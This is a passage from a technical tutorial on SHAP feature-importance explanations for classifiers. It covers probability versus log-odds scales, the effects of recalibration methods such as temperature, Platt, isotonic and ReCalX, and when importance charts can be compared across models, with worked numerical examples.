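| Explain the probability directly | Probability | 0.110 | 0.037 |
| Rescale for each background row | Probability | 0.106 | 0.036 |
| Average probabilities, then take log odds | Log odds | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Rescaling gives global scores close to those from the direct calculation, but in the rows where B is 1 it gives A only 0.01 or 0.02 instead of 0.055. When probabilities are averaged first, B's lead falls from 0.45 to 0.08. Signed means also no longer have to be zero, and B's is +0.41, because the value function is no longer an average of the output being explained.

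### What the SHAP library explains by default

The tree explainer's model_output option defaults to "raw", which means log odds for the gradient-boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM but probability for a scikit-learn random forest. The explainer in RAPIDS, a collection of data-science software for graphics cards, also explains XGBoost classifiers in log odds. According to SHAP's documentation, the random forest gets a separate set of values for each class. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so the two sets differ only in sign and give identical bar charts. An XGBoost chart and a random-forest chart made with default settings therefore have different units, and their bar lengths are not comparable.

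The option's "probability" setting needs background data because the factor in the rescaling formula depends on the score of each background row, and path-dependent SHAP doesn't use individual background rows.

KernelExplainer, the library's version of KernelSHAP, explains whatever function the user supplies. Most users would pass it the model's predict_proba, which returns probabilities. Someone who runs the tree explainer and KernelExplainer on the same XGBoost model can therefore get two different rankings and wrongly blame sampling error.

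KernelExplainer also has a link option, which does nothing by default. If the user sets it to "logit" and supplies probabilities, the explainer averages the probabilities and then reports SHAP values in log odds. This procedure gave 0.49 and 0.57. It makes features interact even in a plain logistic regression. For example, in rows where A is 0, A's SHAP value is −0.46 if B is 0 and −0.42 if B is 1. By default, SHAP's exact explainer and its general-purpose Explainer interface linearise the link, which avoids this interaction. Two explainers with the same link may therefore give different SHAP values.

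We can check which scale a table of SHAP values uses by adding a row's values to the average prediction and comparing the total with the model's predicted probability. The values are on the probability scale if the two match, and in log odds if they match only after we apply the logistic function to the total. This is worth doing by hand because the tree explainer automatically checks the sum only for raw scores.

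The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* demonstrates how scale affects importance, using 500 rows of random normal data and a made-up model. The model's raw score rises by 1 if feature A is above 0 and by 100 if feature B is above 1.5. For a row where both features are 0, the SHAP values are −0.506 for A and −6.0 for B in raw score, but −0.113 and −0.027 in probability. B's value is therefore 12 times as large as A's in raw score but only about a quarter as large in probability. The probability values are almost the same as those for the first row of the running example, −0.113 and −0.022, although the jump for B is 100 instead of 10. They differ slightly mainly because B is above 1.5 in 6% of the rows here, whereas B equals 1 in 5% of the rows in the running example.

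### The case for log odds

A logistic regression is a plain sum on the log-odds scale, so an analyst can read the effect of changing a feature from the SHAP values without knowing the other values in the row.

Log odds also measure evidence. If a positive test result is nine times as common among ill people as among healthy ones, it multiplies the odds of illness by 9 and adds log 9 = 2.2 to the log odds, whatever the risk was before. The same result raises the probability of illness from 50% to 90%, but from 1% to only 8%. SHAP's page on squashing functions makes a similar point about confident predictions. Going from 98% to 99.99% takes about 13 times as much evidence as going from 50% to 60%, although the change in probability is only a fifth as large.

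However, this argument supports log odds as a unit, not the usual way of averaging them. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that SHAP values equal the evidence that features provide under three conditions: the model's probabilities must be correct, unknown features must be drawn from their distribution given the known ones, and the calculation must average probabilities before converting to log odds. Ordinary log-odds SHAP fails the last condition because it averages log odds directly.

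In the running example, learning that B is 0 lowers the probability from 0.635 to 0.616, a change of −0.08 in log odds. Ordinary SHAP gives −0.5, about six times as much, because the rare scores of 10 and 11 raise the average log odds far more than the average probability. Rows where B is 0 supply half of B's score, although learning B's value there tells us very little. An analyst who wants a ranking by evidence should therefore average probabilities before converting to log odds.

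### The case for probability

People usually act on probabilities and find changes in log odds hard to interpret. *Rethinking Log Odds* (Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two borrowers with predicted risks of 10% and 25%. Raising a certain feature by one unit adds 1.61 to each borrower's log odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. The first borrower's risk rises to 36% and the second's to 62.5%. If the lender treats 50% as the threshold for high risk, only the second borrower crosses it, which nobody could tell from the 1.61 alone. Chen and colleagues also say that explanations in probability are easier for non-technical collaborators to understand.

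Probabilities also convert directly into expected costs. If a bank loses $10,000 on each loan that defaults, a SHAP value of +0.05 in probability adds $500 to the expected loss. A log-odds value doesn't convert to a fixed dollar amount, because its effect on the expected loss depends on the applicant's other features.

The probability scale gives little weight to relative changes in small risks. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1% counts for less than raising one from 50% to 52%. That is right for someone counting expected cases, but log odds would be better for a safety engineer looking for factors that multiply a rare risk, because for rare outcomes a change in log odds is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two risks.

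Kumar and Chandran conclude that the scale should depend on how the model is used. They recommend explaining the probability for a model that estimates default rates, and the decision for one that accepts or rejects applications. In their simulation with standard deviations of 2 and 1 and an average score of 0, SHAP values for the decision differed in sign from those for the probability in 17.5% of cases, and from those for log odds in 21.6%, so neither scale closely approximates an explanation of the decision. But Kumar and Chandran also point out that SHAP values for a decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different explanations. For most purposes, this makes the probability a better choice even when the model is used only to accept or reject applications.

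Dervovic and colleagues propose changing the model instead. They replace the logistic curve with a straight line that rises from a probability of 0 at a score of −2.6 to 1 at a score of +2.6, and is flat beyond that. Each unit of score then adds 0.19 to the probability anywhere on the slope, so contributions add up on both scales. In tests on credit data, the change had little effect on the models' calibration or on how well they ranked borrowers. The change helps only if most scores stay on the slope. In the running example, a jump of 10 still takes the probability to its maximum of 1, and A would outrank B in probability, 0.091 to 0.038.

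The logistic curve is nearly straight between probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the choice of scale rarely matters when most predictions fall in that range. It matters most for models with many predictions close to 0 or 1, and recalibration can change how close they are. Computing both rankings is worthwhile for such models. A feature that ranks much higher in log odds than in probability probably acts mainly on cases whose predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1, or has rare effects large enough to push the probability there.

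## What does recalibrating a model do to its SHAP values?

Recalibration passes a trained model's output through a function fitted on held-out data, so that the new probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The model itself stays the same, but its SHAP values usually change. If the function is a straight line on the scale we explain, every SHAP value is multiplied by the line's slope, because SHAP values are linear in the output, and the feature ranking stays the same, but a curved function can change the ranking.

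### Straight lines in log odds

Temperature scaling replaces the raw score z with z/T. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression of the true outcomes on the raw score, which replaces z with az + c. The constant c cancels out, so temperature scaling divides log-odds SHAP values by T and Platt scaling multiplies them by a. In the A + 10B model, a temperature of 4 reduces A's importance from 0.50 to 0.125 and B's from 0.95 to 0.2375, so B's is still 1.9 times A's.

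Prior correction doesn't change log-odds SHAP values, because it only adds a constant to every raw score. If an analyst trained a model on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, but only 5% of real cases are positive, the correction adds log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 to each score.

It doesn't always fix the probabilities, though. Liu (2026) tried it in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* on gradient-boosted models trained with SMOTE, which balances a dataset by creating artificial cases of the rarer class between real ones. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression, a more flexible calibrator, cut it to 0.026.

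The rule for Platt scaling can fail in software. According to scikit-learn's documentation page *Probability calibration*, the library's calibrators take either a classifier's decision function or its predicted probabilities as input. XGBoost's classifier has no decision function, so Platt scaling receives the probability p, and the new log odds are ap + c, which is linear in the old probability rather than in the old log odds.

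The calibrated model's log-odds ranking is then the same as the original model's probability ranking. In the running example, A would come first, with 0.110a against 0.037a for B, although B comes first in the original model's log odds. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) advises converting probabilities to log odds before applying Platt scaling. Temperature scaling in scikit-learn avoids the problem because it takes logarithms of the probabilities first.

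By default, the library trains several copies of the model on different parts of the data, calibrates each one and averages their probabilities. With a fixed background, the SHAP values of the averaged probability are the averages of the copies' SHAP values. This doesn't hold in log odds, and the final prediction no longer comes from a single raw score. Users can avoid the averaging by setting the ensemble option to False or by calibrating a model they have already fitted.

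### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration data. Where a group with higher scores has a lower observed rate than a group with lower scores, the method merges the two into one step. Because the function is not linear in either log odds or probability, it can reorder features on both scales.

Suppose that in the running example, 30% of cases with a score of 0 are positive, 70% of those with a score of 1, and 75% of those with a score of 10 or 11. Isotonic regression replaces the scores with these rates, whose log odds are −0.85, 0.85 and 1.10. In log odds, A's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and B's falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The original model greatly exaggerated B's effect, and the calibrator removed most of the exaggeration.

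Features can also lose credit because of the flat steps. In this example, A has no effect when B is 1, because the scores 10 and 11 now share a probability. If every calibration case on the top step is positive, that step gets a probability of 1. Its log odds are then infinite, so log-odds SHAP values no longer exist and the analyst has to compute SHAP values for the probability instead.

This matters because isotonic regression is often the best calibrator. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) compared calibration methods on data about telephone customers who cancel their contracts. Over 15 random seeds, isotonic regression performed best for four of the five models. Temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights, which penalize errors on the rarer class more heavily.

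Roy blames the failure on probabilities that cluster at both ends of the scale. The failure may also have a simpler cause, since class weights raise the raw scores of all cases and temperature scaling can't subtract a constant to lower them again. A score of 0 means a probability of 0.5 at every temperature.

Platt scaling does have such a constant, and it sometimes calibrates as well as isotonic regression. When Liu calibrated models trained with SMOTE on five datasets, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Platt scaling on the raw scores is therefore a sensible first choice for an analyst who wants to keep a log-odds ranking.

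### How temperature scaling reorders features in probability

On the probability scale, even temperature scaling can change the ranking. The table shows mean absolute SHAP for the running example at several temperatures.

| T | A, log odds | B, log odds | A, probability | B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.181 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.110 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
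| 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

To check the row for T = 4, we convert the new scores of 0, 0.25, 2.5 and 2.75 to probabilities of 0.500, 0.562, 0.924 and 0.940. Switching A from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.062 when B is 0 and by 0.016 when B is 1, a weighted average of 0.060. Switching B from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.424 when A is 0 and by 0.378 when A is 1, an average of 0.401. Multiplying these averages by the frequency factors of 0.5 for A and 0.095 for B gives 0.030 and 0.038.

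A's effect shrinks to about a quarter, because its step was on the steep part of the logistic curve. B's effect shrinks much less, because most of its jump of 10 was on the flat part, where it added almost nothing to the probability. A quarter of that jump still takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.92. The two features swap ranks at a temperature of about 2.9. At very high temperatures, all the scores lie on the nearly straight middle of the curve, so the probability ranking approaches the log-odds ranking.

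Platt scaling can reorder features in the same way, even when it only adds a constant to every score. Subtracting 5 from every score is Platt scaling with a slope of 1, and in the earlier example it put feature B ahead of feature A on the probability scale.

### Does a monotone calibrator preserve importance rankings?

These calibrators are all monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two predictions. People often argue that monotone calibrators must therefore also preserve the ranking of features. Liu, for instance, writes that a "single monotone post-hoc rescaling" can repair a model's probabilities without changing what the model has learned.

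The argument is wrong for mean absolute SHAP. In the table, the four kinds of row stay in the same order at every temperature, yet the features swap places in importance. The argument does hold for measures that depend only on the order of predictions, such as permutation importance based on AUC (the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one). A strictly increasing calibrator leaves that importance unchanged. Mean absolute SHAP also depends on the distances between predictions, which calibrators are designed to change.

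Only a straight-line calibrator preserves the feature ranking for every model. Suppose one feature moves only low scores, and another moves only high scores by a slightly smaller amount. If the calibrator is sufficiently steeper at the high end, the second feature overtakes the first. One can construct such a pair for any calibrator that bends. Under the interventional rule, a feature the model ignores still has a SHAP value of zero after recalibration.

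Liu supports the claim by comparing two gradient-boosted models on credit-g, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 48 features after encoding. One model was trained on the original data and the other after SMOTE. The rank correlation between the two models' mean absolute SHAP scores was 0.96, and the top features kept their order.

This is some evidence that SMOTE didn't change which features mattered, but it doesn't test recalibration, because it compares two separately trained models and applies no calibrator to either. SMOTE also worsened calibration only slightly on this dataset, raising the average calibration error from 0.093 to 0.100. With 48 features, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical shift of about four places, so lower-ranked features may have moved considerably.

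The output scale is uncertain too, because Liu describes the SHAP values as path-dependent and on the probability scale, a combination the SHAP library doesn't support for tree models. Liu acknowledges that the result needs checking on other datasets.

*Local Interpretability of Calibrated Prediction Models* (Kocbek, Kocbek and colleagues, 2020) compares explanations before and after calibration. Its Lasso model uses survey data on older Europeans to predict who will develop diabetes within ten years. For one patient, a 59-year-old man, the paper presents explanations from both SHAP and iBreakDown, a method that reveals features in a single order. With iBreakDown, the top five features stayed the same after calibration, but body mass index fell from sixth place to outside the top ten.

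Kocbek and colleagues chose this patient because the rankings differed, so the case doesn't show how often calibration matters. They preferred the uncalibrated explanation because body mass index is a known risk factor. That is a poor reason, since an explanation should describe what the model does, even if that conflicts with medical knowledge.

### Explaining one model and reporting another

Many analysts report calibrated probabilities but compute SHAP values for the uncalibrated model underneath. This is more likely when the software can't explain the calibrated model directly. For example, an error report on GitHub shows that SHAP's tree explainer doesn't accept an XGBoost classifier inside scikit-learn's calibration wrapper. The easiest workaround is to take the base model out of the wrapper and explain that.

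The effect of recalibration on SHAP values depends on the calibrator. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained a CatBoost model on more than 600,000 emergency visits to Mayo Clinic hospitals. The model overestimated the chance of admission, so they applied Platt scaling with a slope of 1.10 and a constant of −0.74. They must have applied it to log odds, because applying it to probabilities would put every calibrated probability between 0.32 and 0.59. Calibration therefore makes each log-odds SHAP value 10% larger and doesn't change their ranking.

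The explanations for individual patients are more of a problem, because when a patient's chart ends at a probability of 50%, the calibrated probability is only 32%. Brown and colleagues also describe a SHAP value as a shift in the predicted probability, although the tree explainer's default output for CatBoost is in log odds. A reader could easily mistake a value of 0.3 for a shift of 30 percentage points.

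*Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* avoids that confusion by stating that its SHAP values are in log odds. For an exploratory tree model, the mean absolute values are 0.668 for age, 0.338 for albumin and 0.315 for the tumour marker CA-125. The study also found that class weighting had distorted the raw probabilities, and corrected them with logistic recalibration. Recalibrating the log odds this way wouldn't change the order of the three features.

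In *Broader factors associated with current adolescent overweight/obesity status in YRBSS 2023*, isotonic regression lowered a random forest's screening threshold from 0.428 to 0.304. A SHAP feature ranking based on the forest's original probabilities might not hold for the calibrated ones.

The safest approach is to explain the function whose output people will use. KernelExplainer can do this for any calibrated model. For a single tree model with one calibrator, it is much faster to approximate the SHAP values by rescaling the log-odds SHAP values for each background row. The rescaling factor uses calibrated probabilities in the numerator and raw scores in the denominator.

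### Calibration when features are unknown

A model that is well calibrated on real rows can be badly calibrated on the altered rows SHAP creates by filling in unknown features. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) studies how this miscalibration affects explanations.

Their main theorem concerns the payoff used by SAGE, the reduction in loss from knowing a set of features S. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, they show that

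v(S) = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

The first term, the baseline bias, measures how far f_∅, the prediction with no features known, is from P_Y, the true class frequencies. The second is the information that f_S, the prediction with only the features in S known, carries about the outcome Y. The third is the calibration error of f_S.

The expected loss of f_S is the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing the prediction, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The expected loss of f_∅ is the total uncertainty about Y plus the baseline bias. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives the three terms: the reduction in uncertainty about Y, plus the baseline bias, minus the miscalibration penalty.

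For example, suppose the model in the earlier one-feature case predicts 0.95 for the half of the rows where the true probability is 0.8, and 0.05 for the half where it is 0.2. With the feature unknown, the model predicts 0.5, so the baseline bias is zero. The information is 0.193 and the calibration error is 0.140, which leaves a payoff of 0.053. A temperature of 2.12 corrects the probabilities and raises the payoff to 0.193.

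Mean absolute SHAP moves the other way, falling from 0.45 to 0.30 on the probability scale because the corrected predictions are less extreme. The theorem therefore explains how miscalibration affects loss-based importance but doesn't show that calibration makes mean absolute SHAP more accurate.

Calibrating a model on real inputs may not improve its calibration on altered ones. Decker and colleagues replaced parts of images with black pixels and measured the calibration error at each level of replacement. Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error from 0.262 to 0.306 for a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, but reduced it for the other three image models. On tabular data, where they replaced unknown features with their averages, temperature scaling increased the largest error in seven of eight tests.

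Their method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of replacement:

1. Divide the possible shares of replaced features, from 0 to 100%, into ten equal ranges.
2. For each range, take validation rows with known outcomes and replace a random set of features of the right size.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the cross-entropy loss on these altered rows.
4. When computing SHAP values, divide the raw scores for each subset by the temperature for its range.

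With 200 validation rows and ten altered copies of each per range, this reduced the vision transformer's largest error to 0.008.

To test whether the rankings improved, Decker and colleagues averaged Shapley values over 1,000 rows, removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model. On an electricity price dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. They report that whenever the two rankings differed, removing features in the ReCalX order raised the loss more.

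This is good evidence that ReCalX finds features useful for prediction. But a retrained model can rely on features the original didn't, so the test doesn't show that ReCalX better describes what the original model relied on.

### A bound that is too loose

Decker and colleagues also give a guarantee for individual explanations. Let φᵢ be a feature's SHAP value, φᵢ* the value it would have if the model were perfectly calibrated for every subset of known features, and C the largest calibration error over all subsets. With d features, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

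(1/d) Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2C + √(8 log(1/δ))

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9. But SHAP values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the left side can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore always true at this confidence level, and we learn nothing about the explanation from it. More data or better calibration wouldn't help, because the second term depends only on δ and stays at 4.9 even when C is zero and the two explanations are identical.

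The first term is useful by itself. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the squared error in v(S), averaged over rows, is at most C/2. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, so its average squared error is at most 2C. For a small neural network on the electricity data, ReCalX reduced C from 0.153 to 0.016. This lowers the limit on a SHAP value's root mean square error from 0.55 to 0.18, which is still loose but supports the method.

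### Does ReCalX still explain the original model?

For any fixed subset, ReCalX divides the model's scores by a temperature. This change is strictly monotone, so the predicted class stays the same and the prediction carries the same information about the outcome. Decker and colleagues prove that this holds for any strictly monotone calibrator.

However, a feature's SHAP value is an average of the changes in output when that feature is added to different subsets of the other features. ReCalX can use a different temperature before and after the feature is added, so a feature that the model ignores can get a nonzero SHAP value. Suppose a model has two features, A and U, and its output depends only on A. For one row, the raw score is 2 when A is known and 0 when it is unknown. ReCalX has fitted temperatures of 4 when neither feature is known, 2 when one is known and 1 when both are.

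| What is known | Original probability | With ReCalX |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| U only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A only | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| Both features | 0.881 | 0.881 |

For the original model, A gets +0.381 and U gets 0. With ReCalX, adding U after A raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881, so U gets +0.075 and A gets only +0.306. U gets credit because adding it reduces the number of replaced features, which changes the temperature. When a model has many features, adding one often keeps that number within the same range, but for every feature there are some orderings in which adding it moves the number into a new range.

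The ReCalX values therefore describe the original model combined with a rule for how confident to be when features are missing. They may be useful to a researcher looking for informative features, but they are unsuitable for checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature, because a feature the model ignores could appear to matter.

A related method, MCal, allows larger changes than temperature scaling. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out that models' predictions often shift towards one class when features are missing. In their example, a model correctly detects a brain tumour, but its prediction changes to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan. Temperature scaling can't correct this, because it never changes the predicted class.

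MCal multiplies the raw scores by a fitted matrix and adds constants, so that predictions on altered inputs match the class the model predicted for the intact input. Sridhar and colleagues say it "fundamentally alters" the original classifier. For a binary model with a single raw score, one MCal calibrator is linear in log odds, so it can't change the feature ranking on that scale. But the version they recommend fits a separate calibrator for each share of missing features, so, like ReCalX, it can give credit to features the model ignores.

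Recalibrating a model can also make its explanations look more convincing. In an earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), Decker and colleagues compared Shapley values with the parts of images that people consider important. For one image model, ReCalX raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.164 to 0.240. But a model may rely on parts of an image that people would ignore, such as the background, and an accurate explanation would then agree less with human judgement.

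## When can SHAP importances be compared across models?

Analysts often compare two models' SHAP bar charts, for example to see whether a new credit model relies on income more than the old one did. A difference between two bars can reflect a difference in reliance, but it can also come from the units, the rows used to compute the SHAP values, or how extreme each model's predictions are.

### Two charts in different units

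Suppose a random forest and a boosted model have both learned the A + 10B example perfectly, so their predicted probabilities match on every row. An analyst explains both with the same background data and the SHAP library's default output setting. The forest's chart is in probability and shows 0.110 for A and 0.037 for B. The boosted model's chart is in log odds and shows 0.50 for A and 0.95 for B. A reader comparing the bars would conclude that the boosted model relies on B about 26 times as heavily as the forest does, although the two models make identical predictions.

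No fixed factor converts a chart of mean absolute SHAP in log odds to one in probability. Mean absolute SHAP has no upper limit in log odds, but in probability it cannot exceed 0.5 if the features are independent. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Mean squared SHAP is at most that variance, and mean absolute SHAP is at most the square root of mean squared SHAP.

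Regression models can have the same problem. According to the *SHAP reference* in the documentation of DataRobot, a machine-learning company, models of skewed quantities may predict the logarithm and convert it afterwards. Explainers built for a particular model type, such as the tree explainer, then give SHAP values on the log scale, while the general-purpose permutation explainer gives them in the units of the final prediction. In a model of house prices in dollars, a SHAP value of 0.1 could mean an increase of 10.5% or of ten cents, depending on the explainer. Offsets, which are fixed adjustments to a model's output, get no SHAP values, according to the same page. A quantity that one model treats as an offset and another as an ordinary feature therefore appears in only one of the importance charts.

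To compare the forest with the boosted model, the analyst should explain both in probability, using the same rows and the same background. Suppose two hospitals use the A + 10B model, and B is 1 for 5% of patients at the first and 20% at the second. If each hospital uses its own patients as both background and explained rows, B's importance in log odds is 0.95 at the first and 3.2 at the second, even though the model is the same.

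The explanation method also has to be the same for each model. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six attribution methods to the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations was below 0.5.

### Doubling every score

Two charts may not be comparable even if both are in log odds and use the same rows and background. For example, a copy of the A + 10B model with doubled raw scores puts all cases in the same order as the original. It is also equally accurate at a threshold of 50%, because doubling a score never changes its sign. But doubling the scores is the same as using a temperature of 0.5, so every log-odds importance doubles, to 1.00 for A and 1.90 for B.

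On the probability scale, A's score rises to 0.181 and B's falls to 0.029. The scores change only because all the copy's predictions are more confident, but an analyst could easily read the change as a shift from B towards A.

Such differences are common because training choices, such as the number of boosted trees or the penalty on large weights, can change the size of raw scores while barely affecting how the model ranks cases. If a logistic regression separates its training cases perfectly, doubling the coefficients always lowers the training loss, so without a penalty the scores would keep growing for as long as training continued.

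Calibration makes SHAP importances comparable when two models' logits differ only by a constant multiplier. If one model's logits are twice the other's, temperature scaling on the same held-out data would give it a temperature twice as high. The two calibrated models would then produce the same probabilities and the same SHAP values.

### Neural networks with several classes

A neural network that chooses among several classes usually computes one raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

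pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the raw score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The amount can be different for every input, so it can be any function g of the features.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that the gradients of a class score, a common basis for explaining image classifiers, can change arbitrarily while the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. The argument carries over to SHAP by linearity:

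φᵢ(zₖ + g) = φᵢ(zₖ) + φᵢ(g)

For example, let X be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Network P gives three classes the scores X, 0 and −X. Network Q subtracts X from each score, giving 0, −X and −2X. Both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.67 when X is +1 and 0.09 when X is −1. The table shows the mean absolute SHAP value of X.

| Output explained | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
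| Raw scores of P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Raw scores of Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Probabilities of P or Q | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

An analyst who explained class 1 of network Q by its raw score would conclude that X doesn't matter. If U is an unrelated feature that is either +1 or −1, adding 5U to every score would give U an importance of 5 for every class without changing any prediction.

Logistic regression and binary boosted models avoid this ambiguity because they have a single raw score. A two-class network with two softmax outputs avoids it only if the analyst computes SHAP values for the difference between its two raw scores, which is the log odds.

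Trained networks are unlikely to contain an arbitrary g, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that the networks' gradients look structured rather than random. They suggest that raw scores also reflect how typical an input is of the data, and their experiments on small images support a link between the two. If so, an explanation of the raw score for "cat" mixes what makes an image look like a cat with what makes it look like an ordinary photograph.

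### Removing the shared part

The simplest remedy is to explain the difference between two classes' scores, because the shared shift g cancels, leaving log(pⱼ/pₖ). *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies this idea to maps of the image regions that favour one class over another and proves that a shared shift leaves the maps unchanged.

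If there are too many pairs of classes to compare, we can subtract the average over classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) does this with a network's final weights, so that an input that adds equally to every class gets no credit. The same subtraction works for SHAP values. Network Q's values of 0, −X and −2X have an average of −X, and subtracting it gives X, 0 and −X, as in network P.

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, explain all the class probabilities together. For three classes, they turn the probabilities into two coordinates:

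c₁ = (1/√2) × log(p₁/p₂)

c₂ = √(2/3) × log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃)

They then apply Shapley's formula to both, so each feature's contribution is an arrow in a plane. They prove that no other method satisfies the usual Shapley conditions of linearity, symmetry and efficiency in this geometry. In the example, X moves c₁ by 0.71 and c₂ by 1.22 in both networks, so its arrow is 1.41 long. The paper deals with single predictions, but averaging the lengths over rows would give a global score that doesn't depend on g.

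Summing absolute SHAP values over classes is a poor substitute. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) advises against it because the sum loses each class's direction. With raw network scores, the sum is also arbitrary, as the values of 2 and 3 in the table show.

These outputs are easy to mix up. Seldon's *Kernel SHAP explanation for multinomial logistic regression models* compares KernelSHAP estimates with the exact formula for linear models on a dataset of three kinds of wine, and finds that flavanoids and alcohol swap places. The estimates explain the log odds of one class against the other two, while the formula explains that class's raw score, zₖ. In a softmax model, the log odds equal zₖ minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated scores, but Seldon treats the two quantities as the same. The swap may therefore come from explaining two different outputs rather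 than from estimation error.

### Does dividing by the total help?

Many tools rescale importance scores before showing them. DataRobot computes mean absolute SHAP on up to 5,000 training rows and sets the top feature to 100%. It is also common to divide each score by the total, so that each feature gets a share. The table shows the shares for the A + 10B model and its doubled copy.

| Model and output | Share of A | Share of B |
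|---|---|---|
| A + 10B, log odds | 34% | 66% |
| Doubled copy, log odds | 34% | 66% |
| A + 10B, probability | 75% | 25% |
| Doubled copy, probability | 86% | 14% |

Dividing each feature's importance by the total removes any multiplier that all the features share. If a copy of a model doubles the original's log odds, the two models therefore have the same normalized importances in log odds. Their normalized importances in probability can still differ, because on that scale the copy's scores are not a fixed multiple of the original's. Dividing by the total also doesn't make importances in log odds comparable with importances in probability.

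Shares also don't show how much a model's predictions differ between cases. If we divide every score in the A + 10B model by 100, the shares in log odds are still 34% and 66%, but all the probabilities now lie between 0.500 and 0.527. The new model gives almost the same probability to every case, yet its chart of shares is identical to the original's. Printing the total and its unit under the chart would show the difference.

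A feature's share also depends on what else is in the model. Adding the rare feature C, as in the earlier model A + 10B + 20C, cuts A's share from 34% to 27%, although A still adds 1 to the score. Splitting a category into several columns can also raise the total importance, because contributions that used to cancel within one feature now count separately.

### Calibrated models can still differ

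If two models are calibrated and their SHAP values explain predicted probabilities, the sizes of those values mean the same thing in both. For example, a value of 0.05 means five extra expected cases per hundred people. But a model can be calibrated without separating high-risk people from low-risk people. A model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated, and all its SHAP values are zero.

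Suppose half of patients have a condition that raises their risk from 0.2 to 0.8. One clinic records the condition correctly, and another records it wrongly for a third of patients with it and a third of those without it. The calibrated probabilities for patients recorded as having and not having the condition are 0.8 and 0.2 at the accurate clinic, but 0.6 and 0.4 at the less accurate one. The condition's mean absolute SHAP is therefore 0.30 at the first clinic and 0.10 at the second. Both scores correctly describe their models, but the lower score doesn't mean that the condition matters less to patients at the second clinic.

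### Why accurate log odds are not comparable either

Log odds have a further problem, even in models that are correct and calibrated, because a predictor's coefficient can change when an unrelated predictor is added. *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010) illustrates this with artificial data on 10,000 young people, in which IQ and sex both affect who goes to university but are unrelated to each other. A logistic regression on IQ alone gives IQ a coefficient of 0.80, and adding sex raises it to 0.99. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient would stay about the same.

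When a model predicts university attendance from IQ, leaving out sex makes the coefficient on IQ smaller. For each sex, the probability of going to university rises steeply with IQ, but the rise comes at a lower IQ for girls, who are more likely to go. A model without sex as an input has to predict the average of the two curves, which rises more gradually than either.

Mood gives an approximate formula for the shrinkage when the omitted predictor is independent of the others:

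b = β × √( 3.29 / (3.29 + s²) )

Here β is the coefficient in the full model, b is the coefficient after the omission, and s is the standard deviation of the omitted term. The assumed variance of the unobserved variation in logistic regression is 3.29. If β = 1 and s = 2, the formula gives b = √(3.29/7.29) = 0.67. The average b over 1,000 simulated datasets was 0.61. Mood attributes the difference to the distribution of the unobserved variation, which is no longer logistic once it includes the omitted term.

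SHAP values shrink with the coefficient, because in a linear model each one is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. For a normally distributed feature with a standard deviation of 1, mean absolute SHAP would fall from 0.80 to 0.49. If one hospital records a useful blood test and another doesn't, age could have a much higher importance at the hospital with the test, even if the test is unrelated to age and ageing affects patients equally at both.

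Buis (2015) responded to this criticism in a talk called *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. A reasonable defence of the coefficients is that each is correct for the information its model has. Mood likewise says that neither curve is wrong. The error is treating the difference between two coefficients as a difference in how the feature affects people.

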